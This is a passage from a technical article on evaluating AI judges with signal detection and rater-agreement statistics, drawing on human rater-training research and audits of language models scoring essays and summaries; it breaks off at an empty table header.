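Judge A, judge B and the more severe version of B are all this one judge with different cut-offs. Rejecting only the 1s gives A's results, rejecting the 1s and 2s gives B's, and rejecting everything below 4 gives the more severe version's.

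A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots H against F for every possible threshold. The number of points on the curve is one less than the number of scores on the scale, so a four-score scale gives three points. A judge that guesses produces the diagonal, where H equals F, and J is the height of a point above that diagonal. A change in severity moves the judge along its curve, while better discrimination lifts the whole curve.

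The area under the curve summarizes discrimination over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed response shows more evidence of a flaw than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. Joining the three points with straight lines gives an area of 0.80. Stanislaw and Todorov caution that straight lines usually underestimate the area, and a smooth curve with a d' of 1.28 gives 0.82. The equivalent area for judge C is 0.95.

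A developer can also plot an ROC curve for a pass/fail judge if they can read the probability the model assigns to each verdict, because each probability can serve as a cut-off. If the provider hides the probabilities, the developer can run the judge repeatedly on each response and use the share of rejections as a score. Mazaheri and Mazaheri took eight verdicts per solution because a single fixed verdict would not show a small change in the judge's tendency to reject.

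ROC curves also help explain why J is a poor measure of discrimination. Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, showed that every single-number score implies a curve along which it stays constant. For J, that curve is a straight line parallel to the diagonal. If A moved along this line until it rejected 33% of sound responses, it would reject 73% of flawed ones, compared with B's 80%. Swets reports that such lines clearly conflict with the data on human observers, whose curves bend.

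### When the curves differ in width

The formula for d' assumes that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Swets calls equal width a restrictive assumption that data do not support. The assumption could fail for a judge because flaws range from blatant to nearly invisible, which could make the curve for flawed responses wider.

Suppose the curve for flawed responses is twice as wide as the curve for sound ones, and its mean is higher by 2 standard deviations of the narrower curve. At a lenient threshold, the judge rejects 10% of sound responses and 64% of flawed ones, so d' is 1.64. If a new prompt lowers the threshold until the judge rejects half of the sound responses, the judge also rejects 84% of the flawed ones, and d' falls to 1.00. A developer would conclude that the prompt had damaged the judge's discrimination, even though the curves hadn't moved.

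A single pair of rates can't reveal this problem, but graded scores can. If the curves are bell-shaped, a plot of z(H) against z(F) at several cut-offs gives a straight line, and its slope, s, is the width of the sound curve divided by the width of the flawed one. A slope of 1 supports the use of d'. For the four-point judge above it is about 1.02. When the slope is clearly different from 1, an adjusted measure is available:

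d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

In the example with unequal widths, s is 0.5 and d_a is 1.26 at both thresholds. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, argue from simulations that memory researchers should switch to d_a altogether. The risk of using an unsuitable measure is greatest when severity differs between the conditions, as it often will between two judge prompts. Rhodes, Cowan and colleagues (2018) note that researchers can then report differences in discrimination that don't exist.

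### Rates near 0 or 1, and related responses

If a judge rejects every flawed response, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of responses in each group before computing the rates. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values* (Hautus, 1995) compared this correction in simulations with a rule that adjusts only rates of exactly 0 or 1. The log-linear correction was usually less biased, though it always underestimated d' somewhat on average. Both methods did worse as thresholds became more extreme. For a simulated observer with a true d' of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95%, equivalent to a judge that rejects 95% of sound responses, estimates from 100 trials averaged 0.56 under the rule that adjusts only rates of 0 or 1.

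This matters for the restaurant recommendations in the study by Chen and colleagues, because the judges caught nearly all of the flawed ones. As the accounts of the assistant's checking became more elaborate, the most susceptible judge went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%. The paper describes this as a shift in the threshold. In each condition, each judge gave verdicts on 57 flawed and 57 correct recommendations. If this judge caught all 57 flaws both times, the corrected d' falls from about 2.2 to 0.7. Either a pure change of threshold or a real loss of discrimination would produce these counts, because the judge has no room to catch more flaws as it becomes more severe. Using subtler flaws, so that the judge missed some of them, would have distinguished the two explanations.

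Responses that resemble each other cause a different problem: they make estimates look more precise than they are. For example, five answers to each of 20 questions give 100 flawed responses, but if verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 33 unrelated responses. Chen and colleagues collected 4,551 verdicts on only 19 tasks, so they treated the task as the unit when calculating uncertainty. Mazaheri and Mazaheri reused 50 earlier checks as context for 465 sound solutions, so they estimated their margins of error by resampling all the solutions that shared a check as a group. This typically made the interval for their main result 14% wider. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) recommends multilevel regression, which is another way to account for such groups.

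### Why an unchanged d' is weak evidence

Suppose a test of a new prompt finds a clear change in c and no significant change in d'. It is tempting to conclude that the prompt affected only severity, but the same data estimate d' less precisely than c. H and F come from different responses, so if the two groups are independent samples, so are the sampling errors of z(H) and z(F). Variances of independent quantities add up, whether the quantities themselves are added or subtracted, and the ½ in the formula for c becomes ¼ when squared:

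variance of d' = variance of z(H) + variance of z(F)

variance of c = ¼ × (variance of z(H) + variance of z(F))

The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is exactly twice as large for d' as for c. The same ratio holds for the standard errors of the change in each measure between two prompts. A change in d' therefore has to be twice as large as a change in c to reach significance, and detecting a change in d' takes four times as many responses as detecting an equal change in c.

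If we treat the verdicts of judges A and B as separate samples, the change in c is −0.84 with a standard error of 0.14. The change in d' is zero with a standard error of 0.29, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to +0.56. B's true d' could be 1.8, which would raise the area under the curve from 0.82 to 0.90, and this test would probably not detect the improvement. Running both prompts on the same responses usually narrows both intervals, but the interval for d' remains twice as wide as the one for c.

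Mazaheri and Mazaheri apply this argument to their own results. c moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations of three models and five prompt wordings. After correction for multiple tests, 13 of these changes were still significant, but none of the changes in d' were. However, the estimate of d' rose in 13 of the 15 combinations, and the paper concludes only that any improvement was too small for the study to detect.

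The standard error of d' is no longer exactly twice that of c if the sound and flawed responses answer the same questions. A judge may be more likely to fail any answer to a difficult question, which raises H and F together. These shared errors partly cancel in d' but add up in c. If the errors in z(H) and z(F) had equal variances and a correlation of 0.6, d' and c would have the same standard error. Including both a sound and a flawed answer to every question in the test set can therefore make d' easier to estimate.

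### A setting that changed both measures

Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its next word. It rescales the model's probabilities without changing what the model has learned, so it seems it should move only a threshold. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered the prediction that raising the temperature would change c but leave the area under the ROC curve the same, within 0.016. Three small models, two versions of Llama 3 and one of Mistral, answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures. Correct answers were the signal, and the evidence was the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its own answer.

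The prediction failed. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, the area rose by 0.07 to 0.15 in every combination of model and question set, and c rose too. For the Llama model without instruction training, on one set of questions, the area rose from 0.75 to 0.86 and c from −2.51 to −1.43. The model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34%, so the larger area didn't come from greater knowledge. Higher temperatures changed which answers the models wrote and spread out the log-probabilities, which moved correct and incorrect answers further apart on that scale.

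The study measured models' confidence in their own answers, which is a different task from judging. A judge reads the same response at every temperature, but many judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Temperature changes that reasoning, so both measures could change for these judges too.

Cacioli also gave the models a prompt telling them to be conservative. It moved c by only 0.01 to 0.11, but d_a fell by 0.11 to 0.25, and the two instruction-trained models refused 8% and 11% of the questions. These estimates of d_a are less trustworthy than the areas. For the Mistral model at a temperature of 1, the paper reports a d_a of 1.97, but an area of 0.71 corresponds to about 0.8 if the curves are bell-shaped. In a different setting, Dong and colleagues trained models on correct answers about whether to use a tool, and sensitivity rose while the criterion also moved.

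## Agreement statistics and the training of human raters

Researchers who compare an AI judge with human raters usually report an agreement statistic rather than a slope or d'. Some of these statistics drop when a judge becomes harsher and others stay the same, so the choice of statistic can determine whether a new prompt looks like an improvement. Human raters are also worth studying because psychologists have spent decades training them to be less lenient and, less often, checking whether their ratings became more accurate.

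### What each statistic measures

Suppose a human scores four responses 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The judge is one point harsher on every response. Exact agreement, the share of responses with identical scores, is 0. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only the rankings. Both are 1, because subtracting a point from every score preserves the straight line and the ranking.

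Cohen's kappa adjusts exact agreement for chance. If the judge had assigned its four scores at random, it would have matched the human 18.75% of the time on average, so kappa is (0 − 0.1875) / (1 − 0.1875), or −0.23. Unweighted kappa treats a one-point difference as no better than a four-point difference. Quadratically weighted kappa weights each disagreement by its squared difference. The average squared difference is 1 here, compared with 3.5 for random pairings, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71. Krippendorff's alpha has the same structure but pools the raters' scores to calculate chance. It also works with any number of raters and with missing scores. With squared differences, alpha is also 0.71.

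The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses. The consistency form excludes differences between the raters' averages, so it is 1 here. The absolute-agreement form counts those differences as error, so it is 0.77.

Suppose a second judge scores the responses 3, 2, 5 and 4. Its average is the same as the human's, but it reverses the order of the first two responses and also of the last two.

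| Statistic | Harsh judge (1, 2, 3, 4) | Out-of-order judge (3, 2, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | −0.33 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.60 |
| ICC, consistency | 1 | 0.60 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Both judges are off by one point on every response. The correlations and the consistency ICC are clearly higher for the harsh judge, but weighted kappa is only slightly higher. If the harsh judge were two points too low on every response, its weighted kappa would be 0.38, well below that of the judge that gets the order wrong.

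Extra severity can also raise agreement. Suppose the scale runs to 6 and the judge's scores under its old prompt were 3, 4, 5 and 6, each one point above the human's. A new prompt that lowers every score by a point raises exact agreement from 0 to 100% and weighted kappa from 0.71 to 1, although the judge ranks the responses exactly as before. If the old scores had matched the human's, the same change would have lowered both statistics by the same amounts. So when weighted kappa rises after a prompt change, a developer should check whether the correlation rose too. These statistics also treat both raters alike, so in the first example the human could be the one who is a point off.

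Correlation is an imperfect measure of discrimination because severity alone can lower it. If a human scores four responses 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale that starts at 1, a judge that takes two points off each will score them 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the tie at the bottom lowers the Pearson correlation to 0.94. Correlation also fails to detect range compression. A judge that scores the same responses 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5 has a perfect Pearson correlation with the human, but a consistency ICC of only 0.80.

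Kappa also depends on how the scores are distributed. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed human ratings of news summaries, 371 of which had scores from at least two people. For factual accuracy, the scores matched exactly 68.5% of the time on a seven-point scale, but weighted kappa was 0.50. Weighted kappa for coherence was 0.31. Most raters gave mostly 7s, and when nearly all the scores are the same, raters often agree by chance, which kappa discounts.

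### How generalizability theory divides the variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, breaks each score into parts:

score = overall average + response effect + rater effect + remainder

The variance of the response effects measures how much the responses differ in quality, in the raters' shared opinion. The variance of the rater effects measures how much the raters differ in severity. The remaining variance combines random noise with the interaction between raters and responses, such as when one rater likes a response that the others dislike. Separating the interaction from the noise requires each rater to score the same response more than once, which is tedious for people but easy for a language model.

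In the first example, the estimated variances are 1.67 for responses, 0.5 for raters and 0 for the remainder. Responses therefore account for 77% of the total, which is the absolute-agreement ICC, and raters account for 23%. The consistency ICC leaves out the rater variance, so it is 1.67/1.67, or 1. For the out-of-order judge, all the disagreement goes into the remainder because the raters' averages are equal.

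The theory also predicts how much adding raters improves agreement. Averaging the scores of two independent raters halves both the rater variance and the remainder, which would raise absolute agreement in the first example from 0.77 to 0.87.

Like the many-facet Rasch model, this approach has no slope, so compressing the range of the judge's scores adds to the remainder even if the judge ranks everything correctly. A smaller remainder after a prompt change may therefore mean only that the judge now uses more of the scale.

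Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, cites a meta-analysis by Hoyt and Kerns of 79 generalizability studies. On average, the severity of human raters and the interaction between raters and the people they rated accounted for 37% of the variance in ratings, and for 49% when raters had to infer the quality they were rating, such as overall achievement. Both figures combine severity with the interaction, so they don't show how much of the variance a severity correction could remove.

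### Severity among trained raters

Eckes's data came from the April 2002 sitting of the German exam for foreign students, with 29 raters for writing and 31 for speaking. All were experienced teachers or specialists whom the exam board had selected, trained and monitored. Their severities still ranged over 4.26 logits in writing and 2.85 in speaking. The writing range means that the odds of an essay moving up a level were about 70 times higher with the most lenient rater than with the harshest.

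All 29 writing raters had fit statistics within the usual limits of 0.5 and 1.5, so each applied a fairly stable standard, but the standards differed from rater to rater. Two examinees both averaged 4.50 for their essays, but the rating model adjusted one to 4.85 and the other to 4.03. They ended up a full level apart because two of the most lenient raters had scored the second. Adjusting for severity would have changed the level of 13.5% of examinees in writing and 17.1% in speaking. In speaking, 208 of the 231 changes would have raised the examinee's level.

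Some raters were harsher on one criterion than on another, as in the Council of Europe chapter's smaller panel. In writing, 38% of rater-criterion combinations differed clearly from the model's predictions, compared with under 4% of rater-examinee combinations.

Training doesn't remove these differences. In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, Cushing Weigle (1998) had eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters score overlapping sets of essays, drawn from a pool of 60, before and after training for an English placement exam at UCLA. Before training, the inexperienced raters tended to be harsher and less consistent. Training narrowed the gap between the groups and made most raters more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained. The study measured whether raters followed a steady standard, but not whether that standard was right.

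Eckes also cites a study in which differences in severity persisted across three years. He quotes the language-testing researcher Tim McNamara, who concluded that training should aim to make raters consistent with themselves and that the exam board should compensate for the remaining differences in severity.

*Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment* (Eckes, 2020), a later study, measured severity and accuracy separately. Nine trained raters and one expert marked 200 examinees' answers to 15 short listening questions as right or wrong. Working from a list of accepted answers, the raters differed much less than essay raters do. Their severities ranged from −0.02 to 0.26 logits, compared with 0 for the expert. Overall, they agreed with the expert on 92.8% of the answers.

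Raters 3 and 9 had the same severity (0.19 logits) and accepted the same share of answers, about 54%, so their pass rates did not show that they differed in accuracy. Rater 9 was the most accurate of the nine, matching the expert 95% of the time, and Rater 3 was the least accurate, at 92%. The rounded figures imply that, judged by the expert's marks, Rater 3 wrongly rejected 5 or 6 answers in every 100 and wrongly accepted 2 or 3, while Rater 9 wrongly rejected about 4 and wrongly accepted about 1.

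Across all nine raters, the harsher ones were somewhat less accurate (the published severity and accuracy estimates had a correlation of about −0.4). Nine raters are too few to establish a trend, and part of the correlation arises because accuracy is defined as agreement with the expert. Most of the raters were harsher than the expert, which means they must have disagreed with the expert on some answers.

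### Training raters to avoid leniency

Companies also use ratings to decide whom to promote or pay more, and managers often rate their staff generously. One response was rater error training, in which a trainer explains leniency and the halo effect, shows examples of ratings with these faults, and tells raters to avoid them. According to *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990), many studies found that this training made ratings less lenient or reduced halo, but only three studies published before 1981 had checked whether the ratings became more accurate, and none found an improvement.

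Checking raters' accuracy requires trusted scores. In *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1977), Borman had 14 experts rate videotaped performances in two jobs. The experts agreed very closely (a median intraclass correlation of 0.97), so their average ratings could serve as true scores for checking the ratings of 146 students. A follow-up, *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), used videotapes of actors following scripts and tested five rating formats. Stamoulis and others report that the rater training in that study reduced halo without improving accuracy.

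A 1980 experiment by Bernardin and Pence is the closest to a "be strict" prompt. They suspected that error training merely teaches raters a new habit of giving lower, more spread-out scores. Stamoulis reports that the results supported them, with undergraduates who received error training rating less accurately than those who received none.

Bernardin and Pence measured accuracy as the average distance between a rater's scores and the target scores, which combines severity and discrimination. The harsh judge in the earlier example has an average distance of 1 from the human despite a perfect correlation. So the students may have become worse at recognizing good performance, or they may have recognized it as well as before but marked everyone too low. A 1988 study by Hedge and Kavanagh helps distinguish these explanations because it used correlation with the true scores, which a uniform drop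 in ratings would leave unchanged. Stamoulis reports that this correlation also declined after error training.

Cronbach had proposed a more precise way to divide accuracy in 1955, using four components:

| Component | What it compares with the true scores |
|---|---|
| Elevation | The rater's overall average |
| Differential elevation | How each person's average differs from the overall average |
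| Stereotype accuracy | How the average on each criterion differs from the overall average |
| Differential accuracy | Each person's particular strengths and weaknesses across the criteria |

The elevation component of rating accuracy concerns severity, and the other components concern different kinds of discrimination. Stamoulis predicted that error training would improve elevation, since most raters start out too lenient and the training lowers all their scores. A rater can become more accurate in this way without getting better at telling people apart.

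Murphy and Balzer (1989), in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, combined ten studies with 1,096 participants and correlated measures of leniency, halo and restricted range with Cronbach's four components of rating accuracy. The average correlation was 0.05, and even the 90th percentile, after statistical corrections, was only 0.11. They advise against using measures of rater error as indirect evidence of accuracy.

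Such correlations are weak partly because researchers often compute leniency from the ratings alone, so a high average counts as lenient even if the people rated really are good. Bernardin and Pence pointed out that employees are likely to be good, because companies select their staff and weak employees tend to leave. Researchers also defined and calculated the same rating errors in different ways, as Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) found in *Rating the Ratings*, a review of more than 20 articles from three leading journals.

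Ratings can be both lower and more accurate. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, and had them rate videotaped performances with known true scores. Accuracy training, which taught them what each criterion meant and which behaviours to look for, made the ratings less lenient and more accurate. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on leniency or accuracy. People who received both were less accurate than those who received accuracy training alone, so the warnings about rating errors seem to have undone some of the benefit.

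Pulakos's accuracy training resembles what is now called frame-of-reference training. Raters learn what poor, average and excellent performance look like on each criterion, practise on examples, and then see the correct scores and the reasons for them. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) compared it in a meta-analysis with error training, training on the criteria and training in observation. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated that work with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training is effective at improving accuracy.

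The improvement on Borman's measure of differential accuracy was among the largest. Stamoulis criticizes this measure because, as a correlation, it ignores the distance between ratings and true scores. That is an advantage for separating severity from discrimination, since raters could not have improved on it simply by marking everyone down. In Stamoulis's experiment, frame-of-reference training improved all of Cronbach's components except elevation, which also suggests better discrimination.

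Some of the early comparisons unfairly favoured frame-of-reference training. Stamoulis notes that in several of them, only the frame-of-reference group got practice with feedback, and that in one, that group's session appears to have lasted 30 minutes, compared with 15 for error training. The extra practice or time could explain part of the difference, but not why error training sometimes left people less accurate than no training.

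### Rater models applied to human labels for AI

People also supply many of the labels that developers use to train and test AI systems, and the raters' severity affects those labels. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that this problem may be worse in AI development than in exams. Large testing companies have big pools of experienced, calibrated raters, while AI developers often hire crowd workers or temporary experts, so a few unusual raters can have more influence.

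Their news-summary data came from an OpenAI project. Fifteen raters gave 6,312 scores to summaries from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. T5, a model trained on example summaries, had the highest average score among the language models. After Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish adjusted for the raters' severity and their tendency to stay in the middle of the scale, two models trained on human feedback ranked highest, above T5 and the human-written summaries.

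The new ranking may not be reliable. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of every article they worked on, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's scores by a similar amount, and correcting for that shouldn't reorder the sources much. The analysis also fitted a separate rating model for each source, because a joint model could not be estimated. Without an anchor, the 19 scales may have different zero points, which could explain some of the reordering. The paper presents its results as a proof of concept, and they show that using adjusted scores instead of raw ones can change which model looks best.

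A second example comes from the DICES dataset, which contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In the dataset, 123 people from varied backgrounds rated every conversation. *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) used a random subset of five raters and 100 conversations. The raters answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to six questions, such as whether the chatbot's answers were harmful, biased or misleading.

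The raters' severities ran from −0.83 to 1.66 logits, a range of 2.49. The word "severe" is confusing here because a higher score meant more harm, so the most severe rater, who rarely reported any harm, was the most lenient towards the chatbot. The least severe rater's odds of moving up a category, for example from "no" to "unsure", were about 12 times higher than the most severe rater's.

Exact agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 28% to 63%, and the ICC averaged only 0.24 over the six questions. Niu and colleagues argue that each rater was consistent, with infit values between 0.89 and 1.16, and that the raters disagreed because they had different ideas of what is harmful. But an infit near 1 still allows for a lot of noise. Correlations between pairs were also low, averaging 0.23 to 0.37. Correlations ignore differences in overall severity, so the raters seem to have disagreed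 about which conversations were harmful as well as how many. Some of this may come from the one rater who almost never reported harm, since scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything.

Niu and colleagues add that a developer may not want to correct these differences at all. A harsh rater is a source of error on an exam, but when the question is what counts as offensive, a rater who reports more harm than the others may represent people whose views the developer needs to know. Subtracting that rater's "severity" would assume that the average rater is right.

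### How far the findings apply to prompted models

The same statistics work for AI judges, because they use only the scores. Murphy and Balzer's advice not to infer accuracy from measures of rater error is as sensible for models as for people.

The training experiments are a looser analogy. Telling a judge not to be lenient resembles error training, and giving it a rubric with scored examples and reasons resembles frame-of-reference training. If models respond as people did, the first would lower scores without making them more accurate, and the second would improve discrimination. But a language model doesn't rate colleagues it might worry about offending, and the written standard can be included in every prompt, so the model doesn't have to remember it from a training session. The human results can suggest which prompts to compare, but they can't predict how large the effects will be.

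The persistence of severity is even less likely to transfer to AI judges. Human raters kept their differences in severity through training and over several years, while a developer can change an AI judge's severity by editing a sentence in its instructions. Severity is therefore easier to correct in a model, but also easier to change by accident.

When ten people rate a response, their differences in severity partly cancel out, and the rater variance in the average score is a tenth of what it would be with one rater. Ten runs of the same model with the same prompt share one severity, so averaging them reduces only the random noise. If the judge is a point too harsh, its average score will still be a point too low.

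## Audits of language models scoring the same work

When the raters are language models, a fully crossed design, in which every rater scores every response, costs only a few hundred dollars. Several researchers have therefore run audits in which many judges score the same responses under one fixed prompt.

The most detailed of these audits is *LLM Judges as Raters*, by the independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli. Twelve models from four developers, including Anthropic and Meta, each scored 2,377 student essays three times. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. ENEM essays are scored on five criteria, for a total between 0 and 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters marked each essay. Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the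 scores and labelled later analyses as exploratory.

### Severity and ranking across judges

On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. Yet all twelve judges correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. The harshest judge ranked the essays slightly better than the most lenient one (0.53 against 0.50).

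The correlations are close together partly because the human scores are noisy. These scores came from websites that correct practice essays, with one set of marks per essay and no record of who gave them. Random errors in the human scores lower every judge's correlation by the same factor. If the human scores correlated at 0.7 with the essays' true quality, the judges' scores would correlate with it at about 0.67 to 0.80. So the judges may differ more in discrimination than the published figures suggest.

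Sunkavalli also divided the variance of the scores into components:

| Source of variance | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Differences between essay topics | 3.5% |
| Judge severity | 16.7% |
| Interaction between judge and essay | 14.3% |
| Interaction between judge and topic | 1.0% |
| Variation between repeated scores | 7.8% |

Differences in the judges' severity account for about 42% of the variance that doesn't come from the essays or their topics. The interaction between judge and essay accounts for almost as much. It includes real disagreements about which essays are better, but also differences in how much of the scale each judge uses. These shares depend on the sample, which Sunkavalli balanced by human score.

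Audits of other tasks also found large differences in severity between judges that performed similarly. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models mark the same 600 exam answers right or wrong, two models' accuracy differed by 1.2 percentage points on average, but the share of their errors that were wrong acceptances differed by 23.2 points. On the 124 answers where at least 90% but not all of the judge designs agreed, every error by GPT-5.5 was a wrong rejection and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong acceptance. Each judge made only about 20 errors in 600 answers, so these shares are imprecise. For most answers, the correct label was the judges' own majority verdict, which makes the judges look more accurate than an independent check might. Another Gemini model wrote the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured them.

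Judges that give graded scores are often harsher than people. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three fast, inexpensive models with human raters on seven sets of essays, dialogues and answers. All three models gave lower average scores than the humans on six of the seven sets. Higher reasoning effort and more expensive models from the same developers didn't change that count. On a set of essays by English learners, 36.3% of the human scores were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% of any model's scores. Part of that gap depends on rounding. Nearly half of the average human scores for these essays fell halfway between two levels, and the study rounded them up. Rounding them down would have lowered the human average by almost half a level.

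Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine of their main models were harsher than the median human annotator, calling comments hateful more readily. But a scale built only from the models' ratings ordered the comments nearly the same way as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

### Comparison with trained human raters

The two trained raters of each English essay set in Sunkavalli's audit differed in average score by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range. The harshest and most lenient of the eleven AI judges differed by 15% to 33%. Eleven judges will usually span a wider range than two raters, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large as the one implied by the two human raters.

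This result depends heavily on the humans chosen for comparison. Two raters give a very rough estimate of how much trained people differ, and other groups of trained raters have differed far more. In the German exam that Eckes studied, the severities of the 29 writing raters spanned 4.26 logits, compared with 2.72 for Sunkavalli's judges on the Portuguese essays. Logits from different exams aren't strictly comparable, but these figures give no reason to think that models always differ more than people.

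*Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025), a smaller audit, found a more modest difference. Ten models and two certified examiners scored 120 texts by 30 American college students of Chinese. On overall scores, the models' severities ran from −0.37 logits for ChatGPT 3.5 to 1.25 for Gemini 2.0, a range of 1.62, or 0.87 without Gemini 2.0. The examiners were at −0.81 and −0.20, a difference of 0.61. Each severity estimate has a standard error of 0.11.

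A model can match a human's overall severity and still differ on individual criteria. *A Rasch Analysis of Human and Large Language Model Raters* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a model that was about as severe overall as a human expert on school essays, but more lenient on the development of ideas and harsher on language conventions.

### Harshness that varies with essay quality

A judge's severity can also depend on how good the essay is. On the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points below them. The judges seem to have compressed their scores towards the middle of the scale.

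Part of this pattern is regression to the mean. An essay in the top fifth by human score was probably somewhat overrated, so a second score will tend to be lower, whether it comes from a model or a person. The reverse happens in the bottom fifth.

The English essays allowed a fairer test because each had two human scores. Sunkavalli sorted these essays by rater 1's score and compared the judges with rater 2, whose errors did not affect the sorting. In two of the four sets, all 11 judges still scored further below rater 2 as the essays got better. The median slope was −0.72 points in a set with a 5-point range and −3.28 in a set with a 12-point range. Rater 1's scores, compared with rater 2's in the same way, showed the opposite trend in those sets. The third set showed no compression, and the pattern reversed in the fourth, which consisted of long narratives.

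Compression makes a judge too harsh on strong essays and less harsh, or even lenient, on weak ones, so adding the same number of points to every score can't correct it. The test compares only averages, so it also can't distinguish compression from poor discrimination.

### Consistency and discrimination

Most judges in Sunkavalli's audit gave similar scores when they marked the same essay again. For nine of the twelve, one score was enough to reach a reliability of 0.80, and the other three needed the average of two. Much of the remaining variation came from the temperature setting of 0.7, which makes a model's output partly random. Lowering it to 0 removed 38% to 100% of that variation, depending on the judge, and changed average severity by no more than 9 points out of 1,000.

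Consistent scores can still be wrong. For each of the four English sets, Sunkavalli measured the typical distance between the two human raters' scores (the root-mean-square error) and checked whether any judge came closer to the human scores than that. The best judge did so in only one set, with an error of 2.63 points against 2.74 between the human raters. In the others it was clearly worse, for example 0.85 against 0.63. These errors depend on both how severe a judge is and how well it discriminates. On the Portuguese essays, which had only a rough human benchmark borrowed from the English sets, subtracting each judge's average severity narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

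Jiao and colleagues measured consistency differently, with Cronbach's alpha. In their study, a rater's alpha is high when it tends to give the same students good scores on all four tasks. Taking a point off every score doesn't change alpha. ChatGPT 4 and ChatGPT 4o had almost the same severity (0.02 and 0.10 logits) but alphas of 0.66 and 0.81. Gemini 2.0, the harshest model, also had the lowest alpha, at 0.35. But OpenAI o1 was the second harshest, and its alpha of 0.67 was about average for the models. As with other measures of consistency, a high alpha doesn't prove discrimination.

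DeepSeek R1 and one of the examiners were almost equally severe (−0.18 and −0.20 logits), but their infit values were 1.37 and 0.58. Jiao and colleagues interpret the examiner's low value as a possible sign of avoiding very high and very low scores, though strong discrimination also lowers infit. The sample was small, and Jiao, Song and Lee caution in the published version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), that the study can't support a ranking of models.

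A panel of judges can also be very reliable and still disagree with people about quality. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 small open-weight models rate 1,600 news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. They fitted one many-facet Rasch model to these ratings and a separate one to the ratings of eight people. The quality estimates from the language models' ratings had a reliability of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for those from the people's ratings, partly because there were more than twice as many models as people. But the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.37.

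Much of the disagreement came from the human raters, five of whom were crowd workers and three experts. For the seven largest language models, the rank correlation with all eight raters was 0.41, and it rose to 0.69 when Cong and colleagues kept only the experts. A developer who compares judges against careless human ratings can seriously underestimate how well the judges discriminate.

Cong and colleagues also tested whether the same summaries are hard for people and language models to judge. For each rating task (one summary scored on one criterion), they averaged the gaps between each group's actual scores and the Rasch model's predictions. They counted a task as hard for a group if its average gap was above that group's median. The correlation between the two groups' average gaps was only 0.15.

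| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

One possible reason is that checking factual consistency requires comparing each claim with the source article. Correcting for severity wouldn't remove these gaps, because the Rasch model already adjusts for severity. The study doesn't report the severity of individual judges.

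### Version updates and weighted kappa

Developers often replace a judging model with a newer version. Sunkavalli predicted that such updates would change severity but not agreement with humans, as measured by quadratically weighted kappa. Severity changed significantly in all five pairs of older and newer models in the audit, by 19 to 133 points. The prediction failed because weighted kappa also changed significantly in four of the pairs. The result for the fifth was inconclusive.

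| Update | Average score relative to humans | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
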